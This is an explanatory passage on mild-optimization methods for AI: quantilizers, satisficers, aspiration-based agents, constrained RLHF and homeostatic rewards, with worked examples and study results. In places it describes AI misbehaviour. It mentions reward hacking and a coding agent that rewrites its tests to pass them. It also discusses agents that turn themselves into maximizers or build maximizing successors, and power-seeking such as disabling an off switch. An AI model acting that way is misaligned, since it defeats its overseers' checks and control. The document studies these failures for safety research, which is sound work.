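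The point at which a particular reinforcement learning run starts to get worse can usually be found only by observing the run. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models training curves with a closed formula, detects reward hacking by comparing progress on the training reward with progress on a held-out reward. Two of the models tested lagged on the held-out reward throughout training. This method works only if the held-out measure doesn't share the training reward's errors. Fu and colleagues checked their judge model by having two co-authors compare 200 pairs of answers. The two preferred the trained model in 70 and 71.5 percent of pairs, close to the judge's 68.5 percent, but each agreed with the judge on only about 75 percent of individual pairs.

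No one can forecast or detect the decline without measuring the true objective. The gold-model experiments leave out any difference between the gold labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still counts the question of when optimizing a proxy is safe among the field's most important open problems.

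Wahi describes a case in which the proxy alone would have been misleading. An automated search rewrote the prompt of a system that finds and explains defects. One revision adopted the vocabulary that a judge model preferred, which raised the judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The system's precision at identifying defects, which Wahi measured separately, did not change.

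## How much protection does a quantilizer give?

Developers who can't predict when a proxy reward will become misleading can limit how much training or sampling raises the probability of any single output. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a rule in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the trusted distribution, and picks from it at random.

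The fraction q is a share of probability, not of the number of actions. Here is a small example with q = 0.1.

| Action | Score | Trusted probability | Quantilizer's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 3.3 |
| D | 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |

Action D fits entirely inside the top tenth, so its probability is divided by 0.1. Action C lies across the cutoff and gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it always picks the highest-scoring action that the trusted distribution can produce. The trusted distribution, the scores and q fully specify the quantilizer's target distribution in advance.

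### The guarantee

Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. By construction, Q(a) is at most P(a)/q. Let c(a) be any nonnegative harm that the score leaves out.

1. The quantilizer's expected cost is Σ Q(a)c(a).
2. Replacing each Q(a) with P(a)/q can't lower this sum, because no cost is negative.
3. The expected cost is therefore at most (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a), which is 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution.

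A quantilizer's protection doesn't depend on the developer knowing what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system that is told to cure cancer and lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness. If such a plan is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores.

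No other rule with this guarantee can get a higher expected score than a quantilizer. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does, and all the harm lies in that action, the rule's expected harm is more than 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, and the guarantee fails. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore cap each action's probability at 1/q times its trusted probability. The highest expected score under that cap comes from giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as it allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

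Suppose a choice drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most one in 10,000 per choice. The table shows how this risk adds up over 1,000 independent choices.

| q | Highest probability per choice | Highest probability over 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
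| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

These are worst cases. They happen only if the disaster ranks among the best-scoring actions, because the quantilizer never chooses actions that score badly. But the worst case is the one that matters when the score is flawed, since the flaw may be that disasters score well.

### Whole plans and single steps

A developer can quantilize a complete plan or each step of it, and quantilizing each step gives much weaker protection. Suppose a system makes two independent choices, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Quantilizing each choice at q = 0.1 always gives a pair in which both scores are above 0.9. Such pairs make up 1 percent of the trusted distribution, so each becomes 100 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair as a whole at q = 0.1 makes no pair more than 10 times as likely.

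Quantilizing each of n steps separately can make a whole sequence up to (1/q)^n times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If a language model quantilized each token at q = 0.5, no token would become more than twice as likely, but a 100-token answer could become about 10^30 times as likely.

This doesn't matter if each step does its own separate harm, because the total expected harm is then still at most 1/q times what it was. In the disaster example, the expected number of disasters over 1,000 choices rises from 0.001 to 0.1, a factor of 100. The danger comes from harm that depends on a combination of steps, such as a harmful program whose individual lines are all ordinary.

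Quantilizing whole plans avoids this danger but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 1,000 independent steps, with each step's score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing from the best 1 percent of whole plans raises the average score per step from 0.50 to only about 0.52, because nearly all long random plans are about equally good. Choosing each step from its own top 1 percent would raise the average to 0.995. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

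### A cap on every ratio

A quantilizer limits the ratio Q/P for every action, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average of log(Q/P). The quantilizer's limit also bounds the KL divergence, because an average can't exceed the maximum. With q = 0.01, Q/P is at most 100, so KL(Q‖P) is at most log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

A KL limit doesn't cap the factor by which a model can raise an outcome's probability. With a limit of 4.6 nats, a model could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to 38 percent while keeping the relative probabilities of its other behaviors unchanged. The 0.01-quantilizer has the same KL divergence but can't raise the disaster's probability above 0.01 percent.

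This difference explains why the cap still works when the reward has heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty ineffective. In the earlier example with a 1/t³ tail, a new model could produce errors above 1,000 in 1 percent of its answers with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A 0.01-quantilizer can produce them in at most 1 in 10 million answers. Even if the score were all error, the average error would rise from 1.5 to only about 7. The average error under the trusted distribution must be finite for the cap to work, but the errors can have heavy tails.

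The filtered model, which discards answers that fail a check, is also a quantilizer. Its score is pass or fail, and q equals the reference model's pass rate. If 80 percent of the reference model's answers pass, filtering makes any answer at most 1.25 times as likely, including a harmful answer that the check misses.

### Best-of-n sampling

If q isn't too small, a developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many samples, scoring them, and picking at random from the top-scoring fraction q. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling, which returns the top-scoring of n samples. It has the same kind of cap, because no answer becomes more than n times as likely. Each draw produces answer y with probability P(y), so the chance that y appears in n draws is at most nP(y), and the method can only return an answer it drew.

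Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as a 0.01-quantilizer, but without the sharp cutoff. If no two answers tie, best-of-n makes an answer that outscores a fraction u of the reference distribution n·u^(n−1) times as likely.

| Share of reference answers outscored | Ratio, 0.01-quantilizer | Ratio, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 98% | 0 | 14 |
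| 99.5% | 100 | 61 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 91 |

About 37 percent of the time, none of the 100 samples is in the top 1 percent, and best-of-100 returns something lower.

The KL divergence follows from the same formula. It is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the answers that best-of-n returns, and the average of log u over those answers is −1/n. The result is

KL(best-of-n‖reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

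For n = 100 this is 3.6 nats, about one nat less than for the quantilizer. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that for a language model, whose possible answers are discrete, the formula gives an upper bound that is not always exact.

The cap protects against harms that are rare under the trusted distribution, but it doesn't prevent the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed with best-of-n. A flaw that appears in 1 percent of the reference model's answers can appear in every answer of a 0.01-quantilizer if the proxy reward favors it. With best-of-n at n = 60,000, the largest value in those experiments, even a flaw that appears once in 60,000 reference answers could appear in most of the selected answers.

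### When imitation or maximization is safer

The proof requires hidden costs that are never negative, so the score may leave out harms but not benefits. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) examines what happens without this condition. He splits true performance into the explicit score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations. His reasoning is that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will still show it in the demonstrations.

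If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least the average score of the actions it picks from, minus k/q. The invented numbers below, with k = 0.5, show how this bound could guide the choice of q.

| q | Average score | Largest hidden loss, k/q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 50 | −28 |

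Here q = 0.1 has the best guarantee. If the top tenth averaged only 12, the guarantee at q = 0.1 would be 7, and imitation would be safer. Lowering q is worthwhile only while it raises the score by more than it raises the possible loss.

Small hidden benefits weaken the guarantee a lot. If the hidden part can be as high as +1, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)/q, which is 9 at q = 0.1, leaving 6. Demonstrations that are harmless on average could contain much larger harms offset by benefits elsewhere, and a quantilizer might keep the harms without the benefits.

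Carey works out two other cases. If hidden losses have an upper limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximizing the score or imitating the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. For example, if the highest score is 25 and the loss can't exceed 3, maximizing guarantees 22. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

It isn't obvious which case applies to real tasks. An ordinary business decision can have large unscored effects, both good and bad. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Assuming no hidden benefits seems more reasonable for a narrow task, such as writing a summary, where the score covers most of what the user wants and the remaining worry is that something goes wrong.

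### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, each with a flawed score. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley quickly, but it was scored on how far right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, but it was scored on how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, but true performance was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

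The trusted distribution was a set of games people had played: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey kept the best-scoring fraction q of the games, with q as low as 0.01, and trained a network to imitate them. For comparison, he also trained a network to imitate all the games, and a reinforcement learning agent to maximize the score.

The maximizing agents exploited the flaw in every game. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true performance than these agents in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey's summary that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" holds only when the baselines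 are the maximizing agents.

The results don't follow the theory closely. Video Pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied, because its hidden part was never positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. One possible reason is that the top 1 percent contains about 38 games of Hopper but only 4 of Video Pinball, which is very little data to learn from.

Carey also points out that the theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while a network trained on its choices only approximates one. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a language model to imitate best-of-n answers. The trained model could give an answer a probability of one in a million when the reference model gives it one in a trillion. This would far exceed the cap but barely change the training loss.

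### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that sometimes observe a false reward, for example because a sensor fails in certain places. Its simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. The trusted distribution is uniform over states, and the agent relies on false rewards being rare.

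Rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose at most a fraction f of the states have false rewards, and at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more. The agent then picks a corrupted state with probability at most f/(1 − δ), and otherwise gets a true reward of at least δ. Its average true reward is therefore at least

δ(1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √f, which gives (1 − √f)². The regret, meaning the reward lost compared with an agent that knows the truth, is then at most 1 − (1 − √f)². This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1 percent of states are corrupted and 0.53 if 10 percent are. In the worst case under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward has a regret close to 1 because it goes to a corrupted state.

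Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupted tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but truly gave 0, and up to four goal tiles that truly gave 0.9. The table shows the average true reward and its standard deviation over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard method that maximizes observed reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
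| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.05 ± 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.50 ± 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.35 | 0.77 ± 0.32 |

The value of 0.8 comes from the formula. It worked well with four goals but failed with one, where the assumption that high rewards are common was far from true. The standard deviations are large because the agent makes one random choice and keeps to it, so an unlucky run can earn almost nothing. An average that is acceptable over many runs may not be acceptable if the agent runs only once.

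The protection also depends on what the agent samples. If many policies collect their reward from the same corrupted state, choosing at random among high-reward policies offers no protection. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent that samples among policies relying on separate sets of states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is often weak.

### Choosing the trusted distribution and q

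*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is a model of human behavior. If the model predicts a person almost perfectly, it may give one action nearly all the probability, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. If the model is less certain, some of the variety in its predictions comes from its errors. The earlier imitator, for example, gave 0.5 percent probability to an action the person would never take, so a 0.01-quantilizer could take that action half the time.

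*Embedded Agency* also describes q as a risky setting, because lowering it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the invented example above, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the guarantee from 15 to −28 but still raises the average score, so a developer who watches only the score would keep lowering q.

The hardest case is a task that people can rarely do. If a person would find a successful plan once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of around one in a billion to find one reliably. At that setting, the cap gives no protection against a disaster that is equally rare or more common. The method helps only if good plans are much more common under the trusted distribution than dangerous plans that score as well. Sampling also becomes impractical, because best-of-n would need about a billion samples for each choice, and a faster search might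 not respect the cap.

This may be why LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum about AI and rationality, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. For language models, the closest practical approximation is best-of-n with a modest n.

### Successors and power

An agent that only has to reach a threshold might do so by building another agent that maximizes. MIRI replies that this is a good way to satisfy a threshold but not necessarily to quantilize. If building a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, even when it would score highest.

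The reply depends on how often people hand tasks to optimizers. Engineers write optimization programs all the time, so delegation may not be unusual in a trusted distribution based on their work. If 1 percent of trusted plans involve handing the task to an optimizer, a 0.01-quantilizer could do it every time. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve the quantilizing rule when it modifies itself or builds new agents. The cap on how often the quantilizer builds a given successor doesn't limit what that successor then does.

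Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many ways of making decisions tend to favor actions that keep more options open, which they treat as a form of seeking power. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, one direction leads to death, and the other leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. If the three outcomes have different values, there are six ways to rank them, and in four of these the best outcome requires staying alive. They prove that the same tendency holds for satisficing, best-of-k sampling and quantilizers.

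This result is limited evidence against quantilizers because the proof for them assumes a uniform trusted distribution, under which the agent in the Pac-Man example already stays alive two-thirds of the time. A quantilizer also stays alive two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six assignments, so quantilizing doesn't increase the average tendency to stay alive. If the trusted distribution were based on human behavior, an action such as disabling an off switch might have a probability of one in a million, and a 0.01-quantilizer would take it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. The result does show that choosing randomly among high-scoring actions isn't safe by itself, and that the protection has to come from a trusted distribution that makes dangerous actions rare.

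## What happens when an objective stops at good enough?

*Satisficing* means accepting any option above a threshold, without searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon wrote about this strategy in 1956. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) summarizes his idea as people pursuing their main goal and only making sure that everything else is acceptable. For example, someone looking for a flat might want the shortest commute among the flats they can afford, without also trying to minimize rent.

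A satisficing agent has no reason to push further once it reaches its target, which makes satisficing seem attractive for AI. But the threshold determines only which outcomes are acceptable, not which of them the agent will choose. Suppose a coding agent has to make at least 90 of 100 tests pass. It could repair the program and pass 93, or rewrite the tests and pass all 100. A maximizer would rewrite the tests, while a satisficer might do either, since both meet the threshold. A quantilizer would at least choose in proportion to a trusted distribution, which a threshold alone doesn't provide.

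When training works by small steps, the starting point often determines which acceptable policy the model reaches. If the loss is zero above the threshold, the weights stop changing once the model crosses it, so the model tends to end close to where it began. This may be why the models trained with BLADE's entropy ceiling actually forgot, although the loss also allowed distributions in which they had forgotten nothing. An agent that searches through many possible plans has no similar tendency to settle on one near a starting point.

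### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued that a threshold gives little protection if the agent can modify itself. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If utility is the number of paperclips and the level is 9, the agent can stop when it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten.

In Armstrong's argument, a satisficer could reach its target level by working out a strategy and carrying it out, or by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer, unless others punish it for being a maximizer. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, rewriting is easier. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless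 their designers rule out every variant of this self-rewriting.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. The agent has a target of 9 paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, it is offered 9, and if it refuses those it gets 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below the target. A maximizer would hold out for 10, which raises the expected total to 9.

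Another commenter replied that an agent could choose a whole strategy at the start, including "refuse the 9", without rewriting anything. Armstrong accepted this but took it to mean that the agent already behaves like a maximizer. That is true in the game show, where only the best strategy reaches the target. If the target were 8.5, both strategies would reach it, and the agent would use its tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

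Other commenters wanted to put the limit on the outcome instead of the expected value. Under Armstrong's definition, a gamble with a 10^(−100) chance of producing 10^101 paperclips is acceptable, because its expected value is 10. If utility is the number of paperclips or 9, whichever is smaller, the gamble is worth almost nothing. But this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it can always gain a little by becoming more certain. A 90 percent chance of ten paperclips is worth 8.1, a 99 percent chance 8.91 and a 99.9 percent chance 8.99. Armstrong therefore expects the agent to count its paperclips obsessively. In the terms used for losses, its objective is bounded and its push fades, but it has no attainable optimum if complete certainty is impossible.

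The argument shows less than its title suggests, because a satisficer that can already reach its target has no preference for becoming a maximizer. Rewriting itself as one is among many acceptable actions, and how likely the agent is to choose it depends on how it searches and breaks ties. Forbidding self-modification would not rule out a maximizer, since the agent could build a separate one.

In a later post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong added an upper limit, so that the agent acts to keep its expected utility between two bounds. The agent generally won't become a maximizer or a minimizer of that utility, since maximizing could overshoot the upper bound and minimizing could undershoot the lower one. It could still become a maximizer of some other function, such as one that is 1 when the agent lands between the bounds and 0 otherwise. Armstrong describes the design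 as not directly useful for anything, and the agent can behave oddly, for example by sometimes preferring not to receive information.

### Aiming at an average

The SatisfIA research project has tried to turn two-sided targets into working algorithms. In *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that people may be unable to write down an objective that is safe to maximize. They instead give the agent an *aspiration*, a constraint on what should happen. In the simplest version, from *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the expected total of some quantity must equal a given number, whereas an agent told to reach *at least* that number could still maximize.

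The post's example is an agent that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works; take public transport, which gets there in time with probability 2/3; or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action allows.

| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number |
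|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The agent could consider walking and staying at home. The closest it can get by walking is 3 apples, so it walks and buys one pack with probability 5/6 and otherwise stays at home, which gives an average of 2.5.

The agent could also take public transport, whose range of 2 to 4 includes the target of 2.5. The target lies a quarter of the way along that range, so if the agent reaches the market, it aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It therefore buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. The overall average is 2/3 × 3.75, or 2.5. This rescaling lets the agent decide one step at a time and still meet the target exactly, if its model of the world is correct and the target is feasible.

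Meeting a target on average does not rule out extreme behavior. An agent could meet any feasible target this way by tossing a suitably weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing the quantity. Asked to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm permits more moderate actions, but selecting them requires some other criterion.

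*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each. It can also set limits on probabilities, for example that a desired event happens at least 95 percent of the time and an undesired one at most 1 percent. The paper proves that the agent meets any feasible target of this kind if the environment is finite, the agent knows it completely, and no state can recur.

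Many policies usually meet the target, so Dima and colleagues use safety criteria to choose among them. One criterion favors actions close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people. Another avoids states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, either through a fault or on purpose. They suggest combining such criteria into a score and choosing at random, with better scores more likely to be chosen, because maximizing the score would bring back the problem they want to avoid.

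The guarantee is stronger than any available for a trained language model, but it covers much simpler systems. Jacobs and colleagues assume that people write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's learned model of the world, which excludes an agent made of a single neural network. They also leave out cases where the agent causes something else to maximize, so the design does not yet address Armstrong's worry about successors.

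### A limit on harm during training

Developers of language models more often use a threshold as a side condition, training the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its rate of harmful answers below a limit. *Safe RLHF*, by Dai and colleagues, is a well-known early example. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from people's judgments and adjusts the balance between them during training.

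The standard way to enforce the limit is a multiplier, λ. For a limit of 5 percent, training maximizes

average helpfulness − λ · (harm rate − 0.05) − β · KL(new‖reference).

After each round, a second update adds a step size times (harm rate − 0.05) to the multiplier λ, with a floor of zero. So λ rises while the harm rate is above the 0.05 limit and falls, if it isn't already zero, while the rate is below it.

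This example has a single prompt with two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. The harmful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and the harmless one 0. With β = 0.5, the formula for the KL-anchored optimum gives a harm rate of σ(2(1 − λ)), where σ is again the sigmoid function. The table shows the results if the model reaches this optimum in each round and the step size for λ is 4.

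| Round | λ | Harm rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 88% | +3.32 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 1.0% | −0.16 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 1.3% | −0.15 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 1.8% | −0.13 |
| Eventually | 2.47 | 5.0% | 0 |

The first update pushes the harm rate below the 5 percent limit, and the multiplier then falls until the rate is back up to 5 percent. If harmful answers score well on helpfulness, training produces a model that gives as many of them as the limit allows.

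A fixed penalty weight of 2.47 would give the same optimum, so the two methods differ mainly in which number the developer chooses. The difference matters when conditions change, for example if the harmful answer's helpfulness score is 0 or 2 instead of 1.

| Extra helpfulness of the harmful answer | Harm rate with a fixed weight of 2.47 | Multiplier that gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.47 |
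| 1 | 5% | 2.47 |
| 2 | 28% | 3.47 |

When the weight is fixed, the harm rate depends on how much the harm improves the rest of the objective, and the developer learns that rate only after training. A multiplier lets the developer choose the harm rate in advance, and training finds the weight. This resembles the earlier advice to choose a target failure rate and calculate β from it.

The stated limit has to be attainable. A softmax model's true harm rate is always above zero, so it can never meet a limit of zero. With that limit, the multiplier would keep rising, more and more slowly, and an objective that appears to have an endpoint would be open-ended.

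The multiplier responds only to an average over the training prompts, which can hide frequent failures on jailbreaks, just as it can when a developer sets β. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If a model gives harmful answers to 21 percent of jailbreaks and 1 percent of other prompts, its harm rate is 5 percent in training, where jailbreaks are a fifth of the prompts, but 11 percent if they are half of the prompts after release. New kinds of jailbreak could push it higher. A developer who wants the limit to hold for jailbreaks needs a separate limit and multiplier for them, and has to check both limits on prompts not used in training.

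### Thresholds while the model writes

Different users and tasks call for different thresholds, and training a new model for each would be expensive. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* therefore uses a method called SITAlign, which applies the thresholds as the model generates each token and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

1. It takes ten candidate tokens sampled from the model.
2. It estimates how good the finished answer would be after each candidate, by sampling continuations and scoring them with one reward model for the main goal and one for each side condition.
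3. It estimates the multipliers with a single formula, because repeated updates for every token would be too slow.
4. It reweights the candidates by the exponential of their combined scores, as in the KL-anchored optimum, and draws the next token.

In an invented example with a KL weight of 1, a model chooses token A with probability 0.6 and token B with probability 0.4. Answers that start with A average 5 for helpfulness and −20 for harmlessness, while those that start with B average 3 and −6. Reweighting by helpfulness alone raises A's probability to 0.92. If expected harmlessness must be at least −12, the multiplier on harmlessness is 0.19 and A's probability falls to 0.43. The condition holds on average, but the method still picks A 43 percent of the time, even though A's answers are expected to fall far below the limit.

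The threshold of −12 comes from the paper's own test. The researchers sampled answers to safety prompts from Zephyr-7B and scored their harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless. This supports the idea that a score can be good enough, but GPT-4 still judged up to a tenth of those answers to be harmful.

The researchers mainly compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximizes a weighted sum of the same qualities. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's and counted wins and ties. The researchers set SITAlign's thresholds so that it would win or tie half the time on the constrained quality.

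| Quality to maximize | Quality with a threshold | SITAlign's gain over MOD on the first quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 22.3% |
| Helpfulness | Humor | about 10% |

SITAlign also beat MOD on summary quality when the threshold was on faithfulness to the source. MOD did better on the constrained qualities, including harmlessness. Part of SITAlign's gain therefore reflects a different balance between the main quality and the constrained one, and MOD would probably also have been more helpful with less weight on harmlessness. When the researchers raised SITAlign's threshold, the constrained quality improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell, so a developer gains little by raising the threshold past the point where the constrained quality levels off.

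The paper's two theorems bound how far the method falls short of the ideal on a combined score of helpfulness, KL penalty and side conditions, but they don't guarantee that each condition holds. The multiplier formula is also an approximation, so the actual average can miss the threshold.

It is also unclear whether SITAlign reduces over-optimization. The paper's impact statement says that the approach lowers the risks of over-optimizing a single reward, but its conclusion leaves the effect to future research. One reason for doubt is that the main reward has no threshold. If the helpfulness score is wrong in a way that the side conditions don't measure, only the KL penalty limits how far the method exploits the error.

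### Rewards for restoring a need

A homeostatic reward limits the main reward itself. It is modeled on hunger, which makes eating rewarding only until the animal is full. The designer gives the agent simulated needs that grow over time and rewards it for reducing them.

In Metoyer's version, the agent has three needs, each a number between 0 and 1. It relieves them by seeing something new, picking up an object and opening a door. The *drive* is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step is how much the drive falls, so it is negative when the drive rises. All three needs start at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75.

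The total reward from changes in the drive is capped because the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added. Suppose the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.50, up to 0.60, and down to 0.20. The rewards are 0.25, −0.10 and 0.40, which sum to 0.55, the starting drive minus the final one. The same is true for an episode of any length. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed the starting value of 0.75. Finishing the task adds a separate reward of up to 1.

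Earlier results with this reward showed that an easy-to-use reset button could stop agents from learning a task even though the best policy would still have finished it. Metoyer ran one exploratory round of experiments and then four rounds with predictions fixed in advance. The fourth round overall compared agents with and without the button on the task with a key, a door and a goal. The fifth added a second task: finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball. Normalization here means rescaling the advantages in each training batch to a standard spread.

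| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal behind a door | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Goal behind a door | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Ball behind a door | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

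The homeostatic reward helped until the agents could satisfy it themselves. With normalization on, agents with only the task reward solved the first task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward raised that to all 20 when needs grew slowly, and adding the button as well lowered it to 1.

These agents' choices were close to random overall, so it would be misleading to describe them as devoted to pressing the button. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the button on 14 percent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on only 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 19 to 27 percent when needs grew faster. On the first task, they usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent of episodes. Metoyer prefers to say that the training algorithm, PPO, fails to learn the task, while the rate of pressing adjusts to how fast the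 needs grow.

Metoyer offers an explanation and calls it an untested hypothesis. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a full 640-step episode, which should keep its needs low and earn most of the cap. In a replay, the trained agents earned 93 to 96 percent of the cap. The agent has little left to learn from the homeostatic reward beyond when to press. Pressing brings immediate and frequent relief, whereas a near-random agent seldom reaches the goal, so the frequent small rewards may drown out the rare large one in each batch.

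The training logs fit this account but don't prove it. Most agents reached the goal by chance early in training, yet of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had first partly learned the task. The failed agents seem never to have learned the task, rather than to have learned it and then abandoned it for the button. The role of normalization is unclear, because with it off, agents without any homeostatic reward also failed in all 20 runs.

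The cap didn't prevent other exploits either. With normalization on and no button, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two grew. None did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The behavior reduced their total reward, so it was a failure of learning, like the response to the button. The repeated key drops didn't persist in the second task.

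Penalizing each button press worked better than capping the reward. Metoyer calculated that, on a small simplified grid, the best policy would stop pressing once the penalty exceeded about 0.011 per press. With a penalty of 0.01, agents solved the first task in only 3 of 20 runs. A penalty of 1 restored learning in every run, as did the 0.1 penalty described earlier. Metoyer had expected the 0.1 penalty to fail, with about 3 runs solved. That was one of the 9 hypotheses out of 23 that the experiments did not support.
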